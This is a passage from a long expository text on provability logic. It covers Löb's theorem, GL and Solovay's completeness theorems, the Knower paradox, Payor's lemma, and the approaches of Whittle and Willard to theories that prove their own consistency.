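| 3 | □(L → (□L → p)) | line 2 and **D1** |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → p) | line 3 and **D2** |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □p) | line 4 and **D2** |
| 6 | □L → □□L | **D3** |
| 7 | □L → □p | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □p → p | the assumption that the machine trusts itself about p |
| 9 | □L → p | lines 7 and 8 |
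| 10 | L | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □L | line 10 and **D1** |
| 12 | p | lines 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines hold for every sentence p. Only line 8 uses the machine's trust in itself. The proof does not assume that the machine is consistent, and an inconsistent machine proves p anyway.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists the ingredients of Löb's theorem as the three derivability conditions, under their names from modal logic, and the self-referential sentence. Logicians often omit the sentence because arithmetic always supplies it. For a human believer, it is an assumption that can fail, since the man with rheumatism could have refused to believe that the island has any knights.

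The proof closely resembles Curry's paradox. Let C now be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose C is true. Then what it states is the case, and since C is true, Santa Claus exists. So if C is true, Santa Claus exists. This is what C states, so C is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof has "provable" where this argument has "true". Anyone may go from "C is true" to C, but a machine can go from □p to p only if it proves □p → p. Without line 8, the derivation stops at □L → □p and does not reach p.

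The philosopher Graham Priest (Inference, 2021) thinks the comparison with Curry's paradox should make us uneasy. The usual response to the paradox is to deny that "A is true if and only if A" holds for every sentence A. But every instance of □A → A is true if the machine is sound, and each seems to follow from the meaning of "prove". Priest would rather give up a rule of logic than accept a theory of arithmetic that cannot prove these truths.

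### Which instances of "if I prove p, then p" a machine believes

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial. If a machine proves p, it also proves □p → p, because a conditional follows from its consequent. Together with Löb's theorem, this means that a machine that meets the derivability conditions believes "if I prove p, then p" for exactly those sentences p that it proves. PA believes this about 1 + 1 = 2 but not about 0 = 1. It also lacks this belief about some true sentences, such as the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a statement about colourings of finite sets that has no proof in PA.

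Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if he believes Bp → p only when he believes p. A modest machine does not distrust itself. Distrust would mean proving the negation of □p → p, which is equivalent to □p ∧ ¬p ("I prove p, and p is false"), and a sound machine never proves that. When PA does not prove p, it proves neither □p → p nor its negation, so it leaves open whether a proof of p would be correct.

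Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where p is ⊥. If a machine proves its own consistency, it also proves the equivalent sentence □⊥ → ⊥, and so, by Löb's theorem, it proves ⊥.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a machine T proves □p → p. Adding the axiom ¬p to T gives a new machine that proves ¬□p, the statement that T does not prove p. The new machine also proves that if adding ¬p to T led to a contradiction, T would prove p. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding ¬p to T leads to a contradiction, T proves p.

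This second route matters for Q because the twelve-line derivation cannot be completed without D2 and D3. Pudlák's theorem applies to Q with ¬p added, and we can reason about the new machine's consistency inside the cut where the axioms of S¹₂ hold. Löb's theorem therefore holds for Q too.

### Henkin's sentence

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H for which the machine proves H ↔ □H. H is true if and only if the machine proves it, so it seems H could be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Similarly, PN(PN) could be either true and printable or false and unprintable for the accurate printing machine.

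Löb proved his theorem to answer Henkin's question of whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. For such a sentence H, the machine proves the equivalence H ↔ □H, where □H means that the machine can prove H. Half of this equivalence is □H → H, so by Löb's theorem the machine proves H. Since H asserts that it is provable, it is also true.

Smullyan sets the question on Löb's Island, where for every proposition p some native tells the visitor, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then p is true." Another native tells a type 4 visitor, "You will believe that I am a knight." The visitor will believe that he is a knight, so the native's statement is true and he is a knight. If he had said "You will never believe that I am a knave", the visitor would have correctly believed that he was a knave.

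The diagonal lemma gives a machine four basic sentences of this kind:

| What the sentence is equivalent to | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not prove this sentence" | G ↔ ¬□G | equivalent to ¬□⊥; a consistent machine does not prove it |
| "I prove this sentence" | H ↔ □H | the machine proves it |
| "I prove the negation of this sentence" | N ↔ □¬N | equivalent to □⊥; a sound machine neither proves nor refutes it |
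| "I do not prove the negation of this sentence" | M ↔ ¬□¬M | the machine refutes it |

N is equivalent to □⊥. If N holds, the machine proves ¬N. By D3 it also proves □¬N, and since □¬N is equivalent to N, it proves N as well. It has then proved both N and ¬N, so N implies □⊥. Conversely, an inconsistent machine proves everything, including ¬N, so □⊥ implies N.

### Why a machine never proves "I do not prove p"

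Suppose a machine that meets the derivability conditions proves ¬□p for some sentence p. It also proves the tautology ⊥ → p. By D1 and D2, it proves □⊥ → □p, which is equivalent to ¬□p → ¬□⊥. So it proves ¬□⊥, its own consistency, and is therefore inconsistent. A consistent machine of this kind cannot prove "I do not prove p" for any p.

Löb's theorem also implies that if a machine believes that it does not prove p, then it does prove p, and the belief is false. A conditional is true when its first half is false, so ¬□p implies □p → p. A machine that proves ¬□p therefore proves □p → p, and by Löb's theorem it proves p.

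The restriction applies even to obviously false sentences. PA proves that 1 + 1 is not 3, but it does not prove that "1 + 1 = 3" is unprovable in PA. The result depends on p being a sentence. If a number is not the code of any formula, PA can prove that no proof in PA ends with a line that has that code, because it can prove that every line of a proof is a formula.

Computability alone implies that a sound machine must miss some true sentences of the form "I do not prove p", because no program can list exactly the sentences that PA does not prove. Löb's theorem implies that the machine misses all of them, though it can recognise everything it does prove.

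The machine can believe conditional versions, such as ¬□⊥ → ¬□G ("if I am consistent, I do not prove G"). Adding ¬□⊥ as an axiom creates a new machine that can conclude ¬□G, but □ still refers to the old machine. The new machine therefore believes that the old one does not prove G, and still has no belief of the form "I do not prove p". Adding the new machine's consistency as a further axiom produces a third machine with the same problem.

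Models of ideal knowledge often include negative introspection, the principle that anyone who does not know p knows that he does not know it. For a machine this would be ¬□p → □¬□p. But by the argument above, □¬□p implies □p, and the machine can carry out that argument itself. If it had negative introspection, it could prove that ¬□p implies □p. It could therefore prove □p for every p, including ⊥, and so would believe that it is inconsistent.

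### Provability logic

A type 4 machine is modest because of Löb's theorem, and it can also prove that it is modest. Let X be the sentence □(□p → p) → □p, which means "if I prove that I can trust myself about p, then I prove p". By Löb's theorem, the machine proves X if it proves □X → X. It can do so as follows:

1. □X → (□□(□p → p) → □□p), by D2.
2. □(□p → p) → □□(□p → p), by D3.
3. □(□p → p) → (□□p → □p), by D2.
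4. Together these give □X → (□(□p → p) → □p), which is □X → X.

So the machine is of type G. Smullyan shows that the hierarchy of reasoner types ends at type G, because a type 4 reasoner is modest if and only if he believes that he is modest. Saul Kripke, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin showed that a type 3 reasoner who believes he is modest is of type 4, so D3 follows from the other principles.

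Provability logic, or GL (after Gödel and Löb), expresses these principles without the details of codes and proofs. Its axioms are the tautologies, □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and □(□A → A) → □A. Its rules are modus ponens and the step from A to □A. A translation of a GL formula into arithmetic replaces each letter with an arithmetical sentence and each box with Prov. If GL proves a formula, every machine that meets the derivability conditions proves every translation of it.

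GL also explains why the self-referential sentences in the table above have such simple results. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) restates the known result that a sentence which refers to itself only through its own provability is equivalent to a formula without self-reference. For instance, N is equivalent to □⊥.

One can show that GL does not prove a formula by drawing a finite diagram of points, some above others, in which the formula is false at some point. Each letter is either true or false at each point, and □A is true at a point if A is true at every point above it. Consider a diagram with a single point where p is false. No point lies above it, so □p is trivially true there. This makes □p → p false at that point, so GL does not prove it.

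Löb's axiom holds in every such diagram. Suppose □p is false at some point. Then p is false at some point above it, and since the diagram is finite, we can choose a highest such point. There □p is true and p is false, so □p → p fails. Therefore □(□p → p) is false at the original point, as the axiom requires.

A program can decide whether GL proves a formula by checking only diagrams up to a certain size, whereas no program can decide whether PA proves a given sentence. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) treats GL's decidability as one of its main attractions.

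### Solovay's two theorems

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that if PA proves every translation of a formula, then GL proves the formula. A single translation is not enough. If p is translated as 0 = 0, for example, PA proves the translation, but GL does not prove p.

Solovay's proof translates diagrams into arithmetic. Given a formula that GL does not prove, he takes a diagram where it fails and adds a starting point at the bottom. He then defines a function h that moves upwards through the diagram. *The Σ_1 Provability Logic of HA* (2014) gives the rule that h moves to a new point at step x + 1 only if x + 1 codes a proof in PA that h does not stay at the new point forever.

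If PA is sound, h never moves. If it did, it would eventually stop somewhere, because the diagram is finite. But h moves to a point only when PA has proved that it does not stop there, so PA would have proved something false. PA cannot prove that h never moves, however, and in PA the sentences "h stops at point i" behave like the points of the diagram. Solovay translates each letter as "h stops at one of the points where this letter is true". If PA proved the resulting translation of the formula, it would also prove that h does not stop at the point where the formula fails. Then h would move to that point, but h never moves, so PA does not prove the translation.

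The smallest example has only one point above the start. The sentence "h stops at this point" is then true if and only if PA proves its negation. This sentence is N again, so it is equivalent to "I am inconsistent".

Solovay's second theorem concerns the principles that are true of PA's provability, whether or not PA proves them. It uses a logic called GLS. The axioms of GLS are the theorems of GL and every formula of the form □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. Solovay showed that GLS proves a formula if and only if every translation of it is true of the natural numbers.

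GLS cannot include the rule that infers □A from A. If it did, we could infer □(□⊥ → ⊥) from □⊥ → ⊥, and Löb's axiom would then give □⊥. Together, □⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥ give ⊥, a contradiction. In terms of belief, the machine is sound but does not prove that it is.

| Principle | Does PA prove every instance? | Is every instance true of PA? |
|---|---|---|
| □p → □□p | yes | yes |
| □(□p → p) → □p | yes | yes |
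| □p → p ("if I prove p, then p") | no, only when it proves p | yes |
| ¬□⊥ ("I am consistent") | no | yes |
| ¬□¬□⊥ ("I do not prove that I am consistent") | no | yes |
| ¬□p → □¬□p ("if I do not prove p, I prove that I do not") | no | no |

The two theorems show quite precisely what PA cannot prove about its own provability. Someone who accepts GL and assumes that whatever PA proves is true can derive every true general principle about PA's provability that can be expressed with boxes. PA also proves the principles of GL, so it falls short only because it cannot prove that assumption in general.

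### Weaker machines

Every machine that meets the derivability conditions, including S¹₂, proves all the translations of GL's theorems. Showing that GL is complete for weak machines is harder, because Solovay's proof requires the machine to reason about the function h.

In *On the proof of Solovay's theorem* (1991), Dick de Jongh, Marc Jumelet and Franco Montagna showed that EA is strong enough for this. They also replaced the more powerful self-reference theorem in Solovay's proof with the diagonal lemma. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) states the general result that GL is the provability logic of every machine that can reproduce EA and proves no false sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) aims, as its title indicates, to do without the self-referential construction.

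Below EA the question is much harder. Alessandro Berarducci and Rineke Verbrugge studied a close relative of S¹₂ in 1993 and found limits on its provability logic but did not determine it exactly. In 2020, *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* still described the provability logic of bounded arithmetic as a long-standing open question.

One obstacle is computational complexity. Solovay's proof requires that whenever h reaches a point, the machine proves that it does. Confirming that h reached a point at step x requires checking that no smaller number codes a proof that would have sent h elsewhere. EA can turn a search through all the numbers below x into a proof, even though this proof may be exponentially long in the number of digits of x. But S¹₂ cannot prove that numbers large enough to code such proofs always exist.

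If S¹₂ could prove that every true statement of the form "every y up to t passes this check" has a proof, then NP would equal coNP. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the same for "no" answers. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, so Solovay's proof probably does not carry over to S¹₂ without changes. GL could still be the right logic for some other reason.

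If GL turns out to be incomplete for S¹₂, then S¹₂ proves some general principle about its own provability that PA does not prove about its own. The principle could not be □p → p, because Löb's theorem applies to S¹₂.

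## Giving up a principle of belief to escape Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem holds even for Q, so a machine cannot escape it by using weaker arithmetic. We can instead change the machine's notion of belief. If □ is a new symbol rather than Prov, we choose its axioms and rules, and can leave some out.

The standard logics of knowledge and belief draw on six principles:

| Principle | Formula or rule | S4 | S5 | KD45 |
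|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessitation (compare D1) | from the theorem A, infer □A | yes | yes | yes |
| Distribution (compare D2) | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | yes | yes | yes |
| Truth | □A → A | yes | yes | no |
| Consistency | ¬(□A ∧ □¬A) | follows | follows | yes |
| Positive introspection (compare D3) | □A → □□A | yes | follows | yes |
| Negative introspection | ¬□A → □¬□A | no | yes | yes |

S5 is the usual logic of knowledge, and KD45 is the usual logic of belief. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka preferred S4 for knowledge because he rejected negative introspection. All three logics are consistent. Deleting every box turns each axiom into a tautology, and the rules lead only from tautologies to tautologies, so no contradiction can appear.

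### One self-referential sentence

This check fails if the logic also contains a sentence k with the theorem k ↔ ¬□k, because deleting the box leaves the contradiction k ↔ ¬k. Adding such a sentence makes all three logics inconsistent.

In S4 and S5, Truth and Necessitation are enough to derive a contradiction. The instance □k → k of Truth leads to both ¬□k and k, by the same steps as in the case of Smullyan's conceited reasoner. Since k is a theorem, Necessitation gives □k, which contradicts ¬□k.

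Richard Montague proved this in 1963 for any theory that has a predicate with these two properties and enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma. He and David Kaplan had published a related paradox, the Knower, in 1960. Walter Dean and Hidenori Kurokawa, in an abstract on PhilArchive, say the Knower began as a puzzle about the everyday notion of knowledge.

KD45 lacks Truth, but its other principles still lead to a contradiction in two ways, one of which uses positive introspection. If □k holds, Distribution gives □¬□k and positive introspection gives □□k, and Consistency rules out having both. So ¬□k is a theorem, and hence so are k and □k, which contradicts ¬□k.

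The other argument uses negative introspection. If ¬□k holds, then so does □¬□k, which is equivalent to □k. So □k is a theorem, because its negation implies it. Necessitation then gives □□k, while the equivalence gives □¬□k, and Consistency again rules out having both. A believer who keeps the other principles of KD45 must therefore give up both kinds of introspection.

Richmond Thomason found a version in which the believer's theory of the world stays consistent but the believer becomes inconsistent. Perlis lists the conditions under which an agent believes everything: the agent believes arithmetic and all valid sentences, has positive introspection and Distribution, and believes "if I believe p, then p" for every p. The agent concludes ¬□k and then k from □k → k and k ↔ ¬□k. By positive introspection, the agent also believes □k, which contradicts ¬□k.

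### Operators and the return of self-reference

According to *Doxic paradoxes without self-reference* (2010), Montague and Thomason both concluded that one should express knowledge and belief with operators. If □ is an operator, ¬□x is not a formula, so the diagonal lemma cannot produce k. Grim (1993) quotes Montague and Hilary Putnam in defence of this solution.

In an abstract on PhilArchive, Volker Halbach, Hannes Leitgeb and Philip Welch cite the operator's weaker expressive power as a reason to prefer a predicate. Perlis argues that an agent with common sense needs to generalise about sentences, for example to understand a rule for replacing one word with another. He then shows what happens when an operator language regains this ability.

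Suppose the language has an operator K for knowledge, names for its sentences and a truth predicate. Then K(True(x)) is a formula in which x can be a variable, although K(x) is still not a formula. The diagonal lemma therefore gives a sentence r equivalent to ¬K(True(⌜r⌝)). Since True(⌜r⌝) is equivalent to r, Necessitation and Distribution make K(True(⌜r⌝)) equivalent to K(r). So r is equivalent to ¬K(r), and Montague's argument works as before.

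The liar paradox makes an unrestricted truth predicate inconsistent on its own, so Perlis uses a restricted one. Its rule is True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A\*, where A\* is A with every ¬True(⌜B⌝) changed to True(⌜¬B⌝). This predicate is consistent in ordinary logic, and it still treats r normally because the negation in r is in front of K. The contradiction therefore appears only when the axioms for knowledge are added.

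Another theorem by Perlis, in which substitution itself is an operator, is less relevant. It produces a sentence equivalent to its own negation without mentioning knowledge, so this liar paradox would arise whatever we assumed about belief.

A defender of operators could still restrict the truth predicate to sentences without K. This blocks r, but then the believer cannot say that one of his beliefs about his own knowledge is false. Similar restrictions can make predicates safe. Perlis reports that Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque studied how to keep a predicate version weak enough that its variables add no dangerous new sentences. Safety therefore depends on how much self-reference the language allows, whether it uses operators or predicates.

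### Keeping Truth and Necessitation apart

Since Truth and Necessitation conflict, Perlis proposes two theories that never apply both to the same notion without restriction.

In the theory STAT, belief is Prov, and an agent knows p if he believes p and p is true in the restricted sense. Necessitation holds for belief but not for knowledge, and Truth holds only for knowledge. For example, if C is "the cat is on the mat", STAT proves that the agent knows "C or not C", but for k it proves only that he believes the tautology "k or not k".

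STAT cannot represent much of the ordinary trust people have in their own beliefs, because its belief predicate obeys Löb's theorem. Perlis's example is the belief "if I believe that I have an elder brother, then I have one". Someone could reasonably believe this without believing that he has an elder brother, but STAT proves the conditional only if it also proves that he has one.

The theory DYNA allows such beliefs. To build it, one takes a consistent theory that does not mention belief and chooses a model of that theory, meaning a situation in which all its axioms are true. For every p in the original language, "I believe p" then means "p is true in this model". This makes both "if I believe p, then p" and "if p, then I believe p" true, and DYNA can include as many of them as one likes. It also proves "I believe p" for each theorem p of the original theory, but not in general for theorems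 about belief. Its agent can therefore have sensible beliefs about brothers, but can conclude little about his beliefs about his own beliefs.

Perlis wanted a predicate that combines the advantages of both. With it, the theory should prove "I believe p" exactly when it proves p, including when p is itself about belief. It should also prove "if I believe p, then p" for some p that it does not prove. Perlis left open whether this is possible.

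### Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics

Ahrenbach starts from the view that a logic for people, or for machines that reason like people, must allow self-referential sentences. He considers giving up Truth as a principle of knowledge, but keeps it because otherwise someone could know a falsehood. He also keeps Consistency, and removes both kinds of introspection so that Löb's theorem cannot be derived.

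His logics have separate operators K for knowledge and B for belief, and share these principles:

- Distribution for both K and B
- Necessitation for K
- Truth for K: Kp → p
- Consistency for B: ¬(Bp ∧ B¬p)
- knowledge implies belief: Kp → Bp

Necessitation for B follows, because the agent believes whatever he knows. Each logic replaces "if I believe p, I believe that I believe p" with a weaker axiom that connects belief to knowledge.

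| Logic | Its own axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Bp → ¬B¬Kp | if I believe p, I do not believe that I fail to know p |
| Supported | Bp → ¬K¬Kp | if I believe p, I do not know that I fail to know p |

The Reasonable axiom implies the Supported one, because an agent who knew that he did not know p would also believe that he did not know it. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger axiom Bp → BKp ("if I believe p, I believe that I know it"), which would restore positive introspection because knowledge implies belief.

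As a result, an agent can believe p without believing that he believes it, know p without knowing that he knows it, or fail to know p without knowing that he fails to know it. Little introspection remains. The logics do prove Kp → ¬K¬Kp, meaning that someone who knows p does not know that he fails to know it, but as Ahrenbach points out, this already follows from Truth.

These logics do not achieve their purpose, because Montague's argument does not depend on positive introspection. K still has Truth and Necessitation, so both logics become inconsistent if they contain a sentence k equivalent to ¬Kk. Ahrenbach calls a logic "Löb-safe" if it fails one of the conditions for Löb's theorem or lacks Consistency. Being Löb-safe blocks one derivation of a contradiction but not Montague's shorter one.

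Ahrenbach supports his logics with diagrams of points like those used for GL. Kk is true at a point when k is true at every point it links to, and the principle Truth requires every point to link to itself. Suppose k ↔ ¬Kk held at every point of such a diagram. If k were false at some point, Kk would be true there, and since the point links to itself, k would also be true there, which is a contradiction. So k would have to be true at every point. But then Kk would be true at every point too, which would make k false. No such diagram can therefore contain the sentence k, so the diagrams establish safety only for a language without it.

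Ahrenbach's argument that the standard logics already contain self-reference is also weaker than it looks, because the self-reference in his example, common knowledge, is harmless. One can define common knowledge with a sentence C equivalent to "p, and everybody knows C". Deleting "everybody knows" leaves C ↔ (p ∧ C), which holds when C is p. A logic can therefore include common knowledge without including k.

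The proposal works better for belief than for knowledge. Without Truth, the principles for B are Necessitation, Distribution and Consistency. The two arguments against KD45 each depend on a form of introspection, and Bruno Whittle's construction, described below, shows that these three principles are consistent even with full self-reference. So an agent can believe that he is consistent if he gives up introspection, but he cannot have a notion of knowledge that satisfies both Truth and Necessitation.

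### Payor's lemma

At least one result like Löb's theorem still holds without positive introspection. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a forum post from February 2023, gives a six-line proof of a lemma by James Payor, using only Necessitation and Distribution. The lemma states that if a machine proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

| Line | The machine proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
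| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | line 1, **Necessitation** and **Distribution** |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | line 4 and **Necessitation** |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, the lemma's proof does not construct a sentence that refers to its own provability or use D3 (□A → □□A). The lemma therefore applies to PA⁻ with Visser's coding of proofs, for which D3 has not been shown.

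Line 4 here is □x → x, the assumption of Löb's theorem, so Payor's assumption is at least as strong as Löb's. The post *Comparing Payor & Löb* calls □x → x "reliability" and belief in reliability, □(□x → x), "trust". By Löb's theorem, trust in x leads to belief in x. By Payor's lemma, if the machine proves that trust in x would make x true, it proves x.

For a machine that meets all three derivability conditions, the assumptions of Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma are equivalent, because trust and belief are equivalent. Without D3, the two assumptions may not be equivalent. A logic with only Necessitation, Distribution and Truth proves □p → p for every p, but it does not prove every p, so Löb's theorem fails. Payor's lemma still holds, because the logic proves □(□p → p) and so can prove □(□p → p) → p only if it also proves p.

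The lemma is more surprising when x is ⊥. The assumption □(□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥ then means "I do not prove that I am consistent". By the lemma, if a machine with Necessitation and Distribution proves this sentence, the machine is inconsistent. The machine can infer from the sentence that it is consistent (line 4), so it proves that it proves its consistency (line 5), which contradicts the sentence.

Payor's lemma avoids the sentence L by assuming more than Löb's theorem does. It therefore does not settle the conjecture in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that Löb's theorem itself can be proved without L, by constructing a proof that refers to itself. Applications of the lemma also still involve self-reference. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates", where the members decide by checking what the group can verify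 about itself, so x already has the circular structure that Löb's proof has to create.

### Whittle's new predicate for provability

In *Proving Unprovability*, Whittle (2017) asks whether one can extend any acceptable theory T to a machine that proves its own consistency. He adds a new predicate, Pr, meant to express provability in the extended machine, not just in T. Pr applies to quoted sentences, so Pr('0 = 1') means that the extended machine proves 0 = 1.

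Whittle's simplest extension, Φ(T), contains the axioms of T, an axiom that Pr applies only to sentences, and all of classical logic. It also has two rules:

- from A, infer Pr('A')
- from ¬A, infer ¬Pr('A')

If T is PA, Φ(T) proves ¬(1 + 1 = 3) and therefore ¬Pr('1 + 1 = 3'). PA cannot prove the corresponding sentence about Prov. Φ(T) also proves ¬Pr('⊥'), but it does not prove the general statement that no sentence and its negation are both provable, because it cannot derive facts about how proofs combine.

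To make this possible, Ψ(T) adds the axiom that if every sentence in a finite set is provable, so is every classical consequence of the set. Any sentence and its negation together imply ⊥, and Ψ(T) proves ¬Pr('⊥'), so it also proves that at least one of the two is unprovable. Ψ(T) also proves that every logical truth is provable, and that a conjunction is provable exactly when both its parts are.

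The rule that leads from ¬A to ¬Pr('A') is correct only if the machine is consistent, so it may seem circular. Whittle justifies it separately by building up the theorems in stages, starting with the logical truths. At each later stage, the theorems so far must count as provable, but whether many other sentences are provable is still undecided. Whatever the machine proves at the next stage is true under every way of deciding this that keeps the set of provable sentences consistent and closed under classical logic. For example, if ¬A is already a theorem, no consistent choice can count A as provable, so ¬Pr('A') is true under all of them. By induction, if T is sound, so is Ψ(T) when Pr means provability in Ψ(T).

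Ψ(T) satisfies D1 and D2, so it has to give up D3 to avoid Gödel's second theorem. Let G be a sentence equivalent to ¬Pr('G'). Ψ(T) proves neither G nor ¬G, and neither Pr('G') nor ¬Pr('G'). The conditional Pr('G') → Pr('Pr('G')') is true because Pr('G') is false, but Ψ(T) cannot prove it. In Smullyan's terms, Ψ(T) is a reasoner of type 3 but not of type 4.

Whittle accepts this loss. He grants that D3 is desirable, since all its instances are true of the machine, but points out that Truth is desirable for the same reason and that no such machine can have every desirable principle. He compares the situation to Saul Kripke's theories of truth, in which "A is true" is true whenever A is, but the conditional "if A, then A is true" is not always true.

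This is a reasonable defence, but the machine's knowledge of what it does not prove is limited. Ψ(T) proves ¬Pr('A') exactly when it proves ¬A, so if its axioms leave A open, it does not prove ¬Pr('A'), even though A is unprovable. If a program can list the axioms of T, an arithmetical formula Prov also expresses provability in Ψ(T), and Gödel's second theorem applies to that formula. Provided that T is sound and includes PA, Ψ(T) proves ¬Pr('⊥') but not ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝). It cannot prove that Pr and Prov agree, although they apply to the same sentences.

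Whittle's predicate also partly answers Perlis's question. Φ(T) and Ψ(T) prove Pr('A') exactly when they prove A, and both prove Pr('0 = 1') → 0 = 1 without proving 0 = 1. One can also add Pr('p') → p for every p in the language of T, including those that T leaves undecided. The stage argument still works if we consider only choices under which no false sentence of T's language counts as provable. Montague's theorem rules out extending this to every sentence that contains Pr.

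### Restricting self-reference or classical logic

Whittle describes another classical extension, Θ(T), that keeps all three derivability conditions and still proves that no sentence and its negation are both provable. It does this by giving up self-reference. T may contain any amount of arithmetic, but Pr must apply to sentences rather than their code numbers, and the language must be too weak to build G. Although Pr is grammatically a predicate, it avoids the paradox in the same way an operator does.

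The non-classical extension, Δ(T), keeps self-reference and proves that G is unprovable. Whittle calls a sentence A a loop if T proves that A is equivalent to Pr('A') or to ¬Pr('A'). A proof in Δ(T) can mark any loop as an exception. The machine may then infer ¬Pr('A'), but it may not go on to infer A, even if A follows by classical logic.

Suppose c is a name for the sentence ¬Pr(c), which therefore means "I do not prove this sentence". Δ(T) marks this sentence as a loop and proves ¬Pr('¬Pr(c)'). It also proves that c is the sentence '¬Pr(c)'. In classical logic, one could then replace the quoted sentence with c to obtain ¬Pr(c), but the mark blocks this step. Otherwise, the machine would prove a sentence that it had proved to be unprovable.

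Henkin's sentence H, which is equivalent to Pr('H'), is also a loop. PA proves its own version of H by Löb's theorem, but Δ(T) proves that H is unprovable and therefore false.

| Extension | Does it prove that no sentence and its negation are both provable? | Does it prove that G is unprovable? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(T) | no, only ¬Pr('A') for each A it refutes | no | D2 and D3 |
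| Ψ(T) | yes | no | D3 |
| Θ(T) | yes | its language contains no such G | self-reference through Pr |
| Δ(T) | yes | yes | closure under classical logic; D2 and D3 in general |

Δ(T) satisfies the instances of D2 and D3 used in the proof of Gödel's second theorem. The proof fails because the machine may not draw the last classical inference, from ¬Pr('G') to G. Whittle stresses that classical logic still preserves truth here, and that Δ(T) merely leaves some true consequences unproved. But the restriction blocks some very basic inferences. Δ(T) proves ¬Pr(c) ∧ 0 = 0 without proving ¬Pr(c), and in some cases it proves both A and A → B but not B.

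## Machines that prove their own consistency

Whittle's machines keep ordinary arithmetic and change the notion of provability. Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, instead kept standard notions of proof and weakened the arithmetic below Q. Even Q has function symbols for successor, addition and multiplication, so it assumes that every number has a successor and that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard's *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001) describes machines that drop some of these assumptions and can then have an axiom stating their own consistency.

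Willard calls a machine self-justifying if it proves its own consistency, by some reasonable definition of consistency, and really is consistent. The first condition alone is easy to meet.

### An axiom about itself

We can give any machine A an additional axiom S: "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of A together with this sentence." The construction uses the same self-substitution as the diagonal lemma:

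1. Let R(y, g) mean that y codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of A and one extra axiom. The extra axiom is the sentence we get by putting the numeral for g into the formula with code g.
2. Let Θ(g) be the formula ∀y ¬R(y, g).
3. Let n be the code of Θ(g), and let S be the sentence Θ(n).

In S, the extra axiom is the sentence we get by putting n into formula number n. Formula number n is Θ(g), so the extra axiom is Θ(n), which is S itself.

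If we add S to PA, S means that the whole enlarged machine is consistent, whereas ¬□⊥ would mean only that PA is. The enlarged machine can therefore prove its own consistency in one line. But it also meets the derivability conditions, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. S is then false, although PA was consistent without it. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, notes that Kleene, Rogers and Jeroslow all warned of this danger, and that most logicians have hesitated to use such axioms.

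### Arithmetic without growth

Willard's basic functions include subtraction (with 0 in place of negative results), division rounded down, maximum, logarithm and root. None of them gives a result larger than its largest input.

The machine can still express sums and products as relations between three numbers. It can write x + y = z as z − x = y, provided that z is at least x. For x · y = z, where x and y are not 0, Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, uses the two conditions z ÷ x = y and (z − 1) ÷ x < y, with division rounded down. For example, 12 is the product of 3 and 4 because 12 ÷ 3 is 4 and 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3. The result of 13 ÷ 3 also rounds down to 4, but 13 is not the product because 12 ÷ 3 is not less than 4.

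The machine can use this relation to prove that if z is the product of x and y, then z is also the product of y and x. This does not imply that x and y have a product. Multiplication is total for a machine if the machine proves that for all x and y there is a z with x · y = z.

Willard's machine IS(A) borrows from a stronger theory A, such as PA. It has four groups of axioms:

1. a constant for each natural number, with axioms that fix its value
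2. the basic properties of the non-growing functions, and the axiom that addition is total
3. for each sentence p of the form "every number passes this mechanical check", the axiom "if some number codes a proof of p in A, then p"
4. the sentence S, which states that this whole system has no proof of 0 = 1

Because of the third group, IS(PA) proves a version of every theorem of PA that has this form, such as the theorem that no square is twice another positive square. In the 2013 paper, Willard replaces this infinite group with a finite one. The resulting machine proves only a coded equivalent of each theorem, and it cannot always prove the equivalence, though PA can.

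In IS(A), the word "proof" in S refers to semantic tableaux. To prove p with a tableau, one assumes ¬p and breaks sentences down into their parts, starting a new branch for each side of an "or". The proof is complete when every branch contains a sentence and its negation. Tableaux lack modus ponens, which ordinary (Hilbert-style) proofs can use to apply a lemma repeatedly. Tableaux prove the same theorems, but their proofs are sometimes more than exponentially longer. A weak machine may therefore be able to prove that no tableau proves 0 = 1 without being able to prove the same of ordinary proofs.

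### Why slow growth prevents a contradiction

Assume the axioms of PA are true, and suppose that IS(PA) were inconsistent. Let y be the smallest number that codes a tableau proof of 0 = 1. Willard shows that some branch of this tableau contains only sentences that are true when we consider just the numbers below y.

S is false under our assumption, because y codes a proof of 0 = 1. But no number below y codes such a proof, so S is true of the numbers below y. The other axioms are true of all numbers. Apart from the axiom for addition, they never require a new number to exist, so they remain true when we ignore the numbers from y upwards.

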